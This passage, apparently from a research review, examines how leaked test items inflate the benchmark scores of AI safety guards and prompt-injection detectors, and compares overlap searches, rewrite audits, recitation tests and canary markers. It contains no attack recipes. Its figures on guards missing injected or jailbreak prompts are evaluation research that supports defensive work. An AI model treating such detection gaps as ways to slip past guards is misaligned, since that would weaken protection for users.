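| Source | What counts as a match | What the developers remove |
|---|---|---|
| *Infini-gram* | 80% of a document's 13-grams occur in the test data | Training document |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | An uncommon shared 13-gram, or a high share of 7-grams | Training text |
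| *K2-Horizon* | Weighted score of 0.85, from 8-token sequences for questions | Training document |
| *Hubble* | Whole text, or half-length sequences for long texts | Training document, or the test item if it is short |
| Górski and colleagues | Whole text after normalising | Test item, or the entire benchmark |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Over 50% overlap in some stages, whole messages of 40 characters or more in the largest | Training row |

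The thresholds in this table aren't interchangeable. A cut-off of 0.85 on weighted 8-token sequences and one of 0.5 on word 3-grams apply to different measures of overlap, and neither is stricter in every case. An evaluator has to choose n, the denominator and the threshold together, preferably by testing them on copies and non-copies from the dataset in question.

### Screening near-duplicates with MinHash

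Comparing every text with every other is slow. A corpus of 464,092 rows, the size of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training set, contains about 108 billion pairs. MinHash is a shortcut for finding the pairs worth comparing, and Oblakov and colleagues used it to screen their corpus for near-duplicates.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either text. The program hashes all the n-grams of a text, keeps only the smallest value, and repeats this with many different hash functions, for example 128. For a random hash function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of the 128 values that agree estimates the similarity with a standard error of at most about 0.044. The program can group the values and compare only texts that agree on a whole group,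 which skips nearly all of the 108 billion pairs.

Jaccard similarity, unlike containment, treats the two texts alike. The two network prompts share seven 3-grams out of 13 in total, so their similarity is 0.54. If a 500-word page quotes the test prompt in full, the similarity is only 0.02. MinHash is therefore good at finding slightly edited prompts of similar length, but it can miss a test prompt inside a long document or conversation. Finding those requires a separate containment search.

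### Searching by meaning and reading the results

A paraphrase may share almost no word sequences with the original. To find paraphrases, the evaluator can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The evaluator then finds each test item's nearest neighbour in the training data, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

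The drawback of embedding search is that it can match texts on the same subject even if neither copies the other. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this problem for cybersecurity benchmarks in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They searched public training datasets for exact matches, then used 8-grams to find items with more than half their tokens in a matching passage. They then ran an embedding search with a cut-off of 0.8 and used a language model to check whether close pairs were true matches.

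Exact and 8-gram searches of the Tülu 3 dataset found none of the 500 questions in the CyberMetric-500 benchmark. The embedding search flagged 140 questions (28.0%), of which three (0.6% of the benchmark) remained after the language model's review. A typical near miss from the lower end of the similarity range paired a benchmark question about the security risk of comparing strings with "==" with a training question about how "==" and "===" differ in JavaScript.

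An evaluator who relied on the embedding search alone would have discarded more than a quarter of the benchmark with very little reason. But the figure from the review could be too low, because Weerawardhena and colleagues say the review covered a subset of the matches. The same problem is likely with guard datasets, since many of their prompts are short requests about the same few harms.

Their search could also miss near-duplicates because it discarded pairs with a similarity above 0.95. They assumed exact matching would already have caught these pairs, but exact matching fails if one word changes, and an 8-gram search fails on a short prompt like the network example. All three searches would miss such a pair if the embedding model scored it above 0.95. It is safer to keep every pair above the lower cut-off and remove the exact matches afterwards.

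Someone then has to read the borderline pairs. *Hubble*'s developers inspected their matched documents by hand. Pairs above the cut-off can reveal only false alarms, so it is useful to read some just below it to look for missed copies. With guards, the reader should see both labels but not the guard's verdicts, because knowing which items the guard got right could affect which ones the reader removes.

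### When cleaning deletes the safe examples

In the network example, the test prompt asks how to break into someone else's network and is unsafe, while the training prompt asks about the user's own network and is safe. The training prompt is an example of the distinction the guard is supposed to learn, not a leaked copy of the test item.

A rule that deletes every training text with a containment above 0.5 would delete that lesson. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would keep it, but would also keep a true near-copy in which "neighbour's" had become "landlord's", because that text also has a containment of 0.70. No threshold on word overlap can separate the two, so the evaluator has to look at the meaning and the label.

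While developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful training examples with safe ones on the same subject where they could. Their Russian test sets use similar pairs, such as drugs with pharmacology and fascism with the history of fascism. They tried a stricter rule for near matches, but it removed too many of the safe Russian examples. So in the stage that supplied most of the final corpus, they deleted only exact whole-message matches of at least 40 characters and flagged near matches for inspection.

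Losing the safe half of such pairs should make a guard block too much, because it would learn from the remaining examples that the topic itself is harmful. Oblakov and colleagues don't report training a guard on the over-cleaned data, so the size of the effect is unknown. They report that an earlier version's FPR on safe English text fell from 0.591 to 0.153 when they switched to a curated mix of sources and pairs, but they also changed other parts of the mix.

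Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat better evidence in *StepGuard*. They built a guard that checks the actions of AI agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out tasks. When they added examples of agents using potentially risky tools for ordinary purposes, while keeping the number of training examples constant, F1 on one benchmark rose from 69.2 to 75.2.

A reasonable compromise is to delete exact copies automatically and have a person review near matches, starting with pairs whose labels agree. A near match with the opposite label is often a useful contrast, though it can also be a labelling mistake. Manual review is slower than applying a fixed threshold, and a developer with millions of near matches could read only a sample.

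### Cleaning the training data or the test

A developer who finds overlap before training can delete it from the training data. This keeps the benchmark whole, so the guard's score remains comparable with published scores for other guards. Deletion works best when there are few matches. *Hubble* removed training documents that matched its longer passages, but many of its test items were so short that deleting every matching document could have discarded too much of the corpus. It dropped those test items instead.

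Once a guard has been trained, deleting rows from its training data helps only if the developer retrains it. Otherwise, the evaluator can only drop items from the test, and the shortened test is a new benchmark. Its scores are comparable only if every guard is scored on the same remaining items. Górski and colleagues did this, but they could search only their own training data, so some of the remaining items may still have been in the other guards' training data.

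Dropping matched items also stops making sense once too much of a benchmark appears in the training data. Of the 900 adversarial PL-Guard items, 765 were in Baszta's training data, and the other 135 came from the same small benchmark. Górski and colleagues discarded all 900, but kept KLEJ CBD after finding 14.9% of it in the training data. They don't give a numerical cutoff for discarding a benchmark. Choosing one in advance would prevent a developer from keeping a compromised benchmark because the guard did well on it.

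### Keeping related items together

Developers often make a test set by setting aside part of their own data. If they assign rows at random, repeated prompts, such as those in BeaverTails, can end up in both the training and test sets, creating the overlap that the search is supposed to find.

Zheng and colleagues generate their data in groups of related sequences, which shows the danger of splitting data at random. Each group has an unsafe sequence of agent actions and two safe versions that begin with exactly the same steps but differ at the risky one. (A fourth, harmless sequence uses the same tools in another task.) Suppose a developer assigned each sequence at random, with an 80% chance of going into training and a 20% chance of going into the test. For any test item from the first three, the chance that at least one of the other two was in training would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

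A random split is more likely to leak test prompts into the training data when the dataset contains disguised copies of the same prompt. The main Russian test set for HiveTraceGuard-Pro includes a subset of 795 prompts, nearly all of which also appear in eight altered forms, such as with random capitals or inserted symbols. If a developer randomly put 20% of rows like these in a test set, the chance that all eight other versions of a given test row would also be in the test set is about one in 390,000.

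The solution is to split by group, so that a seed prompt, its translations, its disguised forms, its safe or unsafe twin and the responses to it all go to the same side. The twins belong together even though their labels differ, because a guard trained on one may do unusually well or badly on the other. Either way, the score doesn't measure its performance on unfamiliar prompts.

Developers can form these groups much more easily if they record where each row came from. Oblakov and colleagues stored the source of every mechanically disguised row in its metadata. Without such records, developers can use matches from the containment and embedding searches to link related rows, but stock phrases can link rows that have nothing else in common.

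### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

In their September 2026 audit, Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for overlap too late. While building the corpus, they had compared candidate training rows only with their four internal held-out sets, one of which was the Aegis 2.0 test set. This left out most of the public benchmarks they later reported.

After training the guard, they searched all 736,803 messages and metadata texts in the corpus for items from every benchmark they had scored, except a set reserved for a final test. That set went through only the earlier removal step.

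The evaluators first tested the search with positive controls, which are copies of test items planted on purpose. Full copies reached a containment of 1.000, and copies with 20% of the text cut off reached at least 0.70 in every set. Without such controls, zero overlap could mean either that the data are clean or that the program is broken, for instance because it mishandles Cyrillic letters.

A known leak can also be used to test a search. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched two datasets whose makers said they included benchmark material. In one, the exact search found 97.8% of the mathematics benchmark MATH, but the 8-gram search found only 42.8%. A sound n-gram search should find nearly every verbatim copy that is long enough, so the result suggests that the 8-gram search would have missed many copies in other datasets too.

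The HiveTraceGuard-Pro search found the following overlap. The last column shows how the guard's results changed when the team removed the affected items.

| Benchmark | Overlap | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230 without exact matches, or to 0.809 at the strictest cut |
| Russian prompt injection | At least 27.1% | Recall changes by less than 0.001 |
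| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by no more than 0.017 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42% | F1 changes by less than 0.005 |

The Aegis 2.0 result is the most worrying because the team had already cleaned the training data against that test set. One likely reason for the remaining overlap is that the main stage deleted only exact matches of 40 characters or more, so shorter prompts and edited copies could stay in the data. A developer should therefore search the training data again after cleaning, as this team did, to check that the removal rule worked. The ToxicChat figure covers all 10,166 messages in the release, but the guard was scored on only 5,083 of them, and that half may have had more or less overlap.

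Rescoring changed F1 little, but even the strictest cut must have left about two dozen flagged prompts in the test. Removing 199 exact matches from the 1,964 Aegis 2.0 prompts left F1 almost unchanged, so the guard did about as well on the copied prompts as on the others. The strictest cut removed every prompt with a containment of 50% or more, which left 1,570 prompts and lowered F1 by 0.014. It took out 394 prompts, although the audit had counted about 418 as overlapping, because the team used different matching rules for the two steps.

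A guard may also have benefited from training on the copied prompts even if its score stays stable after they are removed. Those prompts might have been harder than the rest, which would hide the benefit. Training on so many prompts from the same collection could also have made the remaining ones easier for the guard. Testing the removed prompts on a guard trained on independent data would help show whether they were harder. Oblakov and colleagues rescored only their own guard, and they say their checks don't provide clean comparisons with competitors.

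A simpler explanation for the S-Eval change is that the team removed the easiest tenth of the test, which lowers the average whether or not anything leaked. They removed the whole category built on public templates because all the overlap was there. The guard almost always caught attacks in that category, while its recall on the other 9,000 items was 0.784. The new figure is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks, but it also covers a different mix of attacks.

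For Russian prompt injection, rescoring could hardly reveal anything, because with only four misses recall stays close to 1 whichever items the team removes.

The search measured an overlap of only 0.07% for the English translation of that set, which is the clearest sign that it missed translated items. The translation served as an accidental positive control. If the team had also planted some translated and disguised copies, it would have discovered the problem before relying on the result. An embedding model trained on both languages might have found the translations, and so might a search that first translated every item into Russian.

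### Two checks on agent guards

Zheng and colleagues relied on embeddings. For each test item in five agent benchmarks, they found the nearest neighbour among StepGuard's 7,000 training examples. When they compared only the users' instructions, at least 99.7% of the test items in every benchmark had a nearest neighbour below 0.90. This is fair evidence against near-identical instructions. The case is weaker for paraphrases: on one benchmark, TS-Bench-Harm, a quarter of the 416 items had a neighbour at 0.80 or above, the range in which Weerawardhena and colleagues found both real matches and false alarms. (The two teams used different embedding models, so the same number may not mean the same thing.)

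The descriptions of the agents' tools were much more alike. On another benchmark, R-Judge, 28.7% of the items with tool descriptions had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.90 or above in one of the two training sets. Similar tools have similar descriptions, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the overlap affected scores. They trained one version of the guard on 3,000 examples and another on the 2,814 left after removing those with closely matching tools. Average F1 over four benchmarks was 80.9 for the first and 81.1 for the second.

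This is a better test than a similarity score because it measures the effect of the overlap. But scores on individual benchmarks moved by up to about four points in both directions, rising from 86.8 to 91.0 on one and falling from 78.2 to 74.6 on another. Each version was trained only once, so this variation could hide a benefit of a point or two from the overlap. The experiment also left out the second training stage, in which the final guard trained on 4,000 more examples.

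Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, used n-grams to check the training data of their guard, Tri-Guard, which takes an agent's plan and outputs an instruction to proceed, refuse or revise it. They looked for sequences of 1 to 13 words that the training data shared with tasks and tool descriptions from two benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. Short sequences overlapped, as they do in any two English texts, but no sequences of 10 or 13 words did. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that their results reflect "generalization rather than memorization".

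The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the training data contain no long verbatim passages from the texts the team checked. A task of fewer than ten words would show no ten-word overlap even if the training data contained it. More importantly, the team built its 5,288 training tasks by collecting prompts from other safety benchmarks and having GPT-5.4 rewrite many of them. If one of those prompts resembled a test task, the rewriting could remove every long shared sequence without changing the request. An embedding search would have suited this dataset better. For StepGuard, an n-gram search could have found a copied sentence inside a long instruction, where the surrounding text may keep the overall similarity low.

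Both checks also left out some of the text that matters most. Zheng and colleagues compared only user instructions and tool descriptions, but 62.9% of the pool from which they drew StepGuard's training data consists of indirect injections, which reach an agent through the output of its tools. Sun and colleagues compared tasks and tool descriptions but not the stock wording that carries an injected instruction. Either search could therefore have missed a test attack whose exact wording appeared in the guard's training data. To rule that out, an evaluator has to search every field the guard reads, including tool outputs.

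## What can be known when a guard's training data are secret?

Developers can rarely search a competitor's training data, so when a paper calls its benchmark decontaminated, the claim usually applies to only one guard in the results table, the developers' own.

This unequal knowledge can bias the comparison towards either guard. Suppose a published table gives guard A an F1 of 0.86, after its developer removed every match it could find between the training data and the test, and gives closed guard B 0.88. If leaked items account for 0.04 of B's score, A is the better guard. But the table would look the same if B never trained on the test and A's developer missed translated copies that added 0.03 to A's score, in which case B's true lead is 0.05 rather than 0.02.

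Both problems can occur in one comparison. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested Gate, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, on 16 public benchmarks and compared its results with competitors' published scores. They treat a competitor's self-reported score as an upper bound because the competitor may have trained on the same dataset. That is sensible, but the same doubt applies to third-party scores, because the guard may have trained on the dataset no matter who runs the test.

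Gate has its own advantage because its developers score it by five-fold cross-validation. They train on four fifths of the pooled rows, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until they have tested every row. Gate has therefore trained on other items from almost every dataset in the comparison, which may not be true of its competitors. It ranks first on 8 of the 15 datasets with a ranking, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that comes from training on items from the same datasets.

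### Source lists and new items

The easiest evidence to get about a closed guard is whatever its developer has published about its training data. A source list can reveal overlap with a benchmark but can rarely rule it out, because the list may be incomplete and guard datasets contain so much material from one another.

*Reference scorer slate and contamination stratification* (2026), a design note for one developer's prototype, shows how to sort prompt-injection detectors by this kind of evidence. (A later note supersedes parts of it.) It covers eight systems:

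- A word-frequency classifier that the developer trained from scratch is "verified disjoint" from the test data.
- Three classifiers built on the pretrained model ModernBERT are partly disjoint, because ModernBERT's web-scale pretraining data may include the test sources.
- Two ProtectAI detectors have "suspected contamination", because ProtectAI discloses only part of its training data.
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which serve as judges, are vendor black boxes.

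These labels describe how much the developer knows, not how much leaked, so a black-box model could be less contaminated than a suspected one. Each label also applies to a whole system, although a guard can be clean on one benchmark and contaminated on another.

Testing on items written after a guard's release avoids this dependence on disclosure, as long as the vendor hasn't updated the guard since. The evaluator needs only the guard's labels, so this works on any guard. However, a lower score on the new items may just mean that they are harder.

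*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes an earlier test of this kind, GSM1k, which used new arithmetic problems written to match the style and difficulty of the benchmark GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others. An uneven fall is a stronger sign of contamination than an even one, because harder problems should usually lower every model's accuracy.

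New items don't stay new for long, because testing a hosted guard sends the prompts to its vendor, who may keep them. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that evaluations through web interfaces exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets to the companies behind closed models.

### Comparing the original wording with rewrites

An auditor can also reword the existing items. If a model has memorised the published wording, it should do better on the original than on a reworded version with the same answer. Opoku and Banahene based an audit on this idea in September 2026. The audit requires only a record of whether each answer was right, so it would also work on a guard that outputs a single token.

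Each benchmark item had two rewrites that kept its facts, numbers and answer. An item's gap is the guard's score on the original (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus its average score on the two rewrites. A guard that labels the original and only one of the rewrites correctly has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on that item. The public-form advantage is the average gap over all items.

A positive average doesn't prove contamination, because rewriting can make items harder. On one benchmark, HellaSwag, earlier researchers found a gap of about 21 points in base models that they took to be clean. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote control items that had never been public, made rewrites of those too, and measured the gap that rewriting alone produced. The estimate is then

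exposure effect = benchmark gap − control gap

with a margin for sampling error in both gaps. The margin also includes an allowance, ρ, for the possibility that rewriting affects the benchmark items differently from the control items. They set ρ at 2 points for their main result and reported other values alongside it. No data can confirm that 2 points is enough.

They audited five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The ten gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met their rule for claiming an exposure effect. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the benchmark gap was 1.8 points and the control gap was 0.8, which leaves an effect of 1 point. With the full margin, the range for that effect is about −11 to +13 points.

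That range is too wide to be reassuring. In simulations, Opoku and Banahene planted a ten-point advantage and found that their claim rule detected it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The interval for the benchmark gap alone excluded zero in at least 96% of the same audits, but it can't separate exposure from the effect of rewriting. The small control sets, of 60 and 40 items, caused much of the claim rule's low detection rate. Even with 800 benchmark items and 200 controls, the rule would detect a ten-point advantage on GSM8K only 58% of the time.

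### What a rewrite audit misses

The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that a model can apply what it learned from a leaked item to the rewrites. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene contaminated four small models by fine-tuning each one on 100 GSM8K test items mixed with other data. They repeated the training four times. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained on the leaked items, relative to 100 unleaked items.

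| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Gap an auditor would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About three quarters of the average gain carried over to rewrites that were not in the models' training data (interval: half to slightly more than all of it). The leak raised StableLM's accuracy by 18 points, yet an auditor would have found a small gap in the wrong direction. OLMo's figures partly reflect damage from fine-tuning, which greatly lowered its accuracy on the other items, while training on the leaked items protected its accuracy on those.

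In the more extreme ARC experiment, training StableLM on questions with their correct answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original items and 51 on the rewrites, so the audit gap was −2. The rewrites changed each question but kept the answer options word for word, and the model had memorised the answers. When the researchers reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained.

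A rewrite audit may miss even more of the contamination in a guard. The correct label for a harmful request is "unsafe" in any wording, so whatever a guard learned about the request can help it classify both the original and the rewrite. The benchmark score would then overstate performance on unfamiliar requests, and the audit wouldn't show by how much. Nobody has repeated the leak experiments on guards, so this is an extrapolation from models that solve arithmetic and science problems.

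Guard prompts are also awkward to rewrite. A jailbreak's wording may be what makes the request hard to recognise, so changing it can produce a different attack. Opoku and Banahene used a script to check that numbers and answers survived their rewriting, but no such script can confirm that a reworded request is still harmful, so people would have to check.

### How much leakage is detectable?

An audit that finds nothing may have been too small to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how the smallest detectable leak depends on the number of items. Their approximation is

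smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e × √m)

where m is the number of items the auditor tests. The strength of the signal, e, is the difference between the average results on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. The constant 2.486 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many items. With a signal of 0.5, an auditor with 100 items can detect a leak only if it covers about half the benchmark. With 1,000 items the leak must cover 16%, and with 5,000 it must cover 7%.

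Suppose a guard labels 85% of unseen items correctly and 95% of the items it trained on. The formula then gives a signal of 0.10 / √(0.85 × 0.15), or 0.28. On a benchmark with 400 items, the size of HarmBench, an auditor who sees only right and wrong labels could reliably detect a leak only if it covered at least 44% of the items. A leak just below that limit would raise the guard's score by more than four points, enough to reorder many published tables.

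The formula also underestimates how many items are needed, at least for small samples. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine valid test setups, where it gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for an 80% chance of detection. The actual chance with those samples was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the planned test in advance gave more reliable sample sizes.

The greater obstacle for an outside auditor is getting reference data. To estimate the signal, the auditor needs items the guard definitely trained on and similar items it definitely didn't. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that outside auditors of closed models generally lack these. Using an old benchmark as "seen" and new prompts as "unseen" is risky because the two may differ in style. In six of Shihab and colleagues' own setups, a classifier that read only the text could tell seen from unseen items almost perfectly, so any difference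 in a model's behaviour might have come from differences between the texts rather than from memorization.

A report that an audit "found no evidence of contamination" should also state the smallest leak the audit could have detected. If the auditor can't estimate that size, it remains unknown whether the guard was contaminated.

### Test items that base models recite

Language models that write text can provide much more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) tested four public base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. For each benchmark, the study gave the models some solved examples and a question in the benchmark's usual format, let them keep writing after their answer, and checked whether they produced other test items that weren't in their input. A match had to include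 the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

The table shows the share of each test set that the models recited, for six of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
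| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

ERNIE wrote out successive HumanEval test problems in their original order, with their reference solutions and the typo "examble", which is hard to explain unless it had been exposed to the benchmark. The WinoGrande figures are much weaker evidence of exposure because the benchmark's items come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can guess the other. Guard benchmarks that pair safe and unsafe versions of a prompt could falsely suggest exposure for the same reason.

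Qin and colleagues also rescored the models, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. The correction is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The drop shows how much of ERNIE's score came from recited items, but 68.6 is not an estimate of what it would have scored without the leak.

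None of the 20 benchmarks tests safety, so the study doesn't show that any guard benchmark leaked. But it does make contamination through a guard's base model a practical concern, and searching the guard's fine-tuning data would not find that contamination.

Goehausen and Sousa say that public prompt-injection datasets such as BIPIA "almost certainly appear in the pretraining data" of any modern detector built on a foundation model, including their own, and call this "a property of the field". They infer this from how widely search engines and other services index the datasets, not from a search of any training corpus. The inference is plausible, but it does not mean the exposure cancels out when guards are compared. Qin and colleagues found that one base model recited nearly all of HumanEval and another less than a tenth, so two guards built on different base models may have very different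 advantages.

If a guard's base model is public, an evaluator can run the recitation test on it by giving it a few rows of the benchmark and checking whether it continues with the next ones. The guard may be unable to continue text, or its fine-tuning may have suppressed the ability. A positive result would show that the base model had seen the rows, but not that the guard benefits from them. A negative result is weak evidence that the base model had not seen them, because a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it.

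### Markers in the benchmark

Benchmark makers can prepare for later audits by adding a marker to the data before they release it, usually a canary string, which is a unique sequence of characters in the benchmark's files. Honest developers can search for the string and exclude the files that contain it, and outsiders can check whether a language model can reproduce it. But the canary is lost when someone copies only the prompts into a new dataset, as guard developers often do.

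Opoku and Banahene also mention DyePack, a method that plants randomised markers in a benchmark before release. A benchmark maker could adapt the idea to guards by adding 20 harmless nonsense prompts, choosing their labels by coin toss, and having evaluators leave them out of the score. A guard that had never seen these prompts would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels. The method would work even if the guard returned only a label. But it can't help with public benchmarks already in use, and a developer could avoid detection by filtering out the odd prompts.

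The methods differ in what they require of the guard:

| Method | Works on a guard that returns only a label? | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Yes, without any queries | Unlisted sources and altered copies |
| Items written after release | Yes | Small leaks, or leaks masked by easier new items |
| Original against rewrites | Yes | Knowledge that carries over to the rewrites |
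| Planted random labels | Yes | Copies without the planted items |
| Recitation | No, only on its base model | Exposure that left no verbatim memory |
| Canary string | No, only on its base model | Copies without the string |

Guards such as Llama Guard fall between the two groups. They are fine-tuned language models with public weights, so an evaluator can calculate the probability they assign to any text, even if they normally output only a verdict. The evaluator can then check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order, a further test that Opoku and Banahene recommend to auditors who want positive evidence. This test can't be run on a service that returns only labels, because it requires text probabilities.

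### A record for each guard and benchmark

Since none of these methods can certify a closed guard as clean, a results table should show what the evaluator knows about each score. Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form for this purpose. In its contamination section, the reporter marks each of their five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The reporter must also give a reason for each "unknown": nobody outside could verify it, nobody checked, or someone knows but won't disclose it. The other sections cover results by subgroup, how the evaluators ran the model, and whether others can regenerate the test.

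Few evaluations currently report this much. Angulo and colleagues analysed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Only 5% fully reported their controls for direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The form makes missing entries obvious, though it can't prevent false ones.

"Controlled" describes a precaution rather than a finding, so a guard comparison should also report one of three results, clean, overlapping or unknown, for each pair of guard and benchmark. Each result should come with its evidence, as in these entries for guards from earlier sections.

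| Guard | Benchmark | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta | PolyGuardPrompts-PL | Clean of exact copies | Developers' exact-match search found none |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Overlapping, 21.3% | Developers' search of the whole training corpus |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Overlapping, size unknown | A competitor's report about its training data |
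| Llama Guard | Aegis | Unknown, data withheld | Both draw on Anthropic's prompts |

Every "clean" entry should include the kind of copy the search could detect. The entries cover only the data developers used to train the guards, so each base model's pretraining data needs a separate entry, which will usually be "unknown".

The record affects which comparisons a reader can trust. If a guard with a clean record beats one whose status is unknown, the result is fairly safe, because a leak would normally have helped the loser. *Reference scorer slate and contamination stratification* applies this reasoning to its black-box judges, since any lead over them comes despite whatever they memorised. If the guard with the unknown status wins, the benchmark can't show whether it is better or trained on the test data. The reasoning for trusting a clean guard's win fails if that guard trained on other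 data from the benchmark's source, as Gate did, so the record should note that too.

Each entry applies to one version of a guard. Vendors can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the evaluator should record a dated version where the vendor offers one and start a new entry after every update.

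## How much do leaked items raise guard scores?

An entry such as "overlapping, 21.3%" means that a guard's score may be too high, but doesn't show by how much. The inflation is the guard's score minus what it would have scored without training on the test items. Nobody can observe that second score for a released guard, so every study uses a stand-in, such as new prompts, an unfamiliar dataset or a second copy of the model. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the stand-in matches the missing score.

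Arithmetic alone puts some limits on the answer. If a leak helps only with the leaked items, then

inflation = share of items leaked × average gain on a leaked item

and the gain can't exceed the guard's error rate on those items without the leak. Suppose 21.3% of a benchmark leaked, and the guard would have labelled 80% of the leaked items correctly anyway. Even if it memorised every label, its accuracy would rise by at most 0.213 × 20, or 4.3 points. A bigger effect requires a bigger leak, a weaker guard, or a benefit that spreads to items that didn't leak.

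### New prompts and public ones

Some published figures are much larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, a gap of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points.

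These figures are accuracies, so they depend on the mix of harmful and safe prompts, and the two sets have very different mixes. Young describes the public set as coming from JailbreakBench and two collections of jailbreaks, but those sources supply only 900 prompts. To reach the stated 1,300, the set must also include ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, all of them safe. About 500 of the public prompts are therefore safe (38%), compared with 10 of the new ones (7%). (The listed sources add up to 100 prompts too many, but the totals of 935 harmful and 510 safe prompts fit the reported accuracies.)

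A guard that passed every prompt would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a gap of 32 points with no leak. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 32 points higher on the new set than on the public one.

Recall on the harmful prompts avoids this problem. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published totals confine it to a fairly narrow range. It can't be calculated exactly because the paper doesn't give the number of safe new prompts that each guard passed.

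| Guard | Reported gap in accuracy | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap disappears because it missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Most of ShieldGemma-9B's gap also disappears. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out for its generalization, caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged at least a quarter of the safe ones. Its gap is small mostly because it scored low on the public prompts.

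Even after the correction, Qwen3Guard's recall fell by between 53 and 62 points, far more than the sampling error of about 8 points that Young gives for the new set. So something about the new prompts caused the drop, but the drop alone doesn't show whether it was their novelty.

Young's prompts also differ from the public ones in other ways. He wrote them to hide a harmful purpose behind a professional setting, such as a corporate request or a research question, whereas most JailbreakBench prompts ask for something harmful outright. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many content policies would allow that question, so a guard that allows it may be following its own policy correctly. Young also acknowledges that he may have favoured attack styles he expected to succeed.

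A classifier's scores on two sets of prompts can differ widely without any leak. Fomin's classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, and he kept each dataset out of training when he tested on it. This 48-point gap is nearly as large as the one Young found between public and new prompts for Qwen3Guard.

Young makes a similar point in his limitations, listing a shift in prompt type and overfitting to prompt style as alternative explanations to memorization. The study is a good reason to test guards on new prompts, but it doesn't show how much of any guard's public score came from leaked items, because the new prompts changed the task as well as removing the exposure.

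### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (June 2026) reports a starker contrast. The injection detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a 50-item test and 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench. The paper interprets this as memorization followed by a complete failure to generalise.

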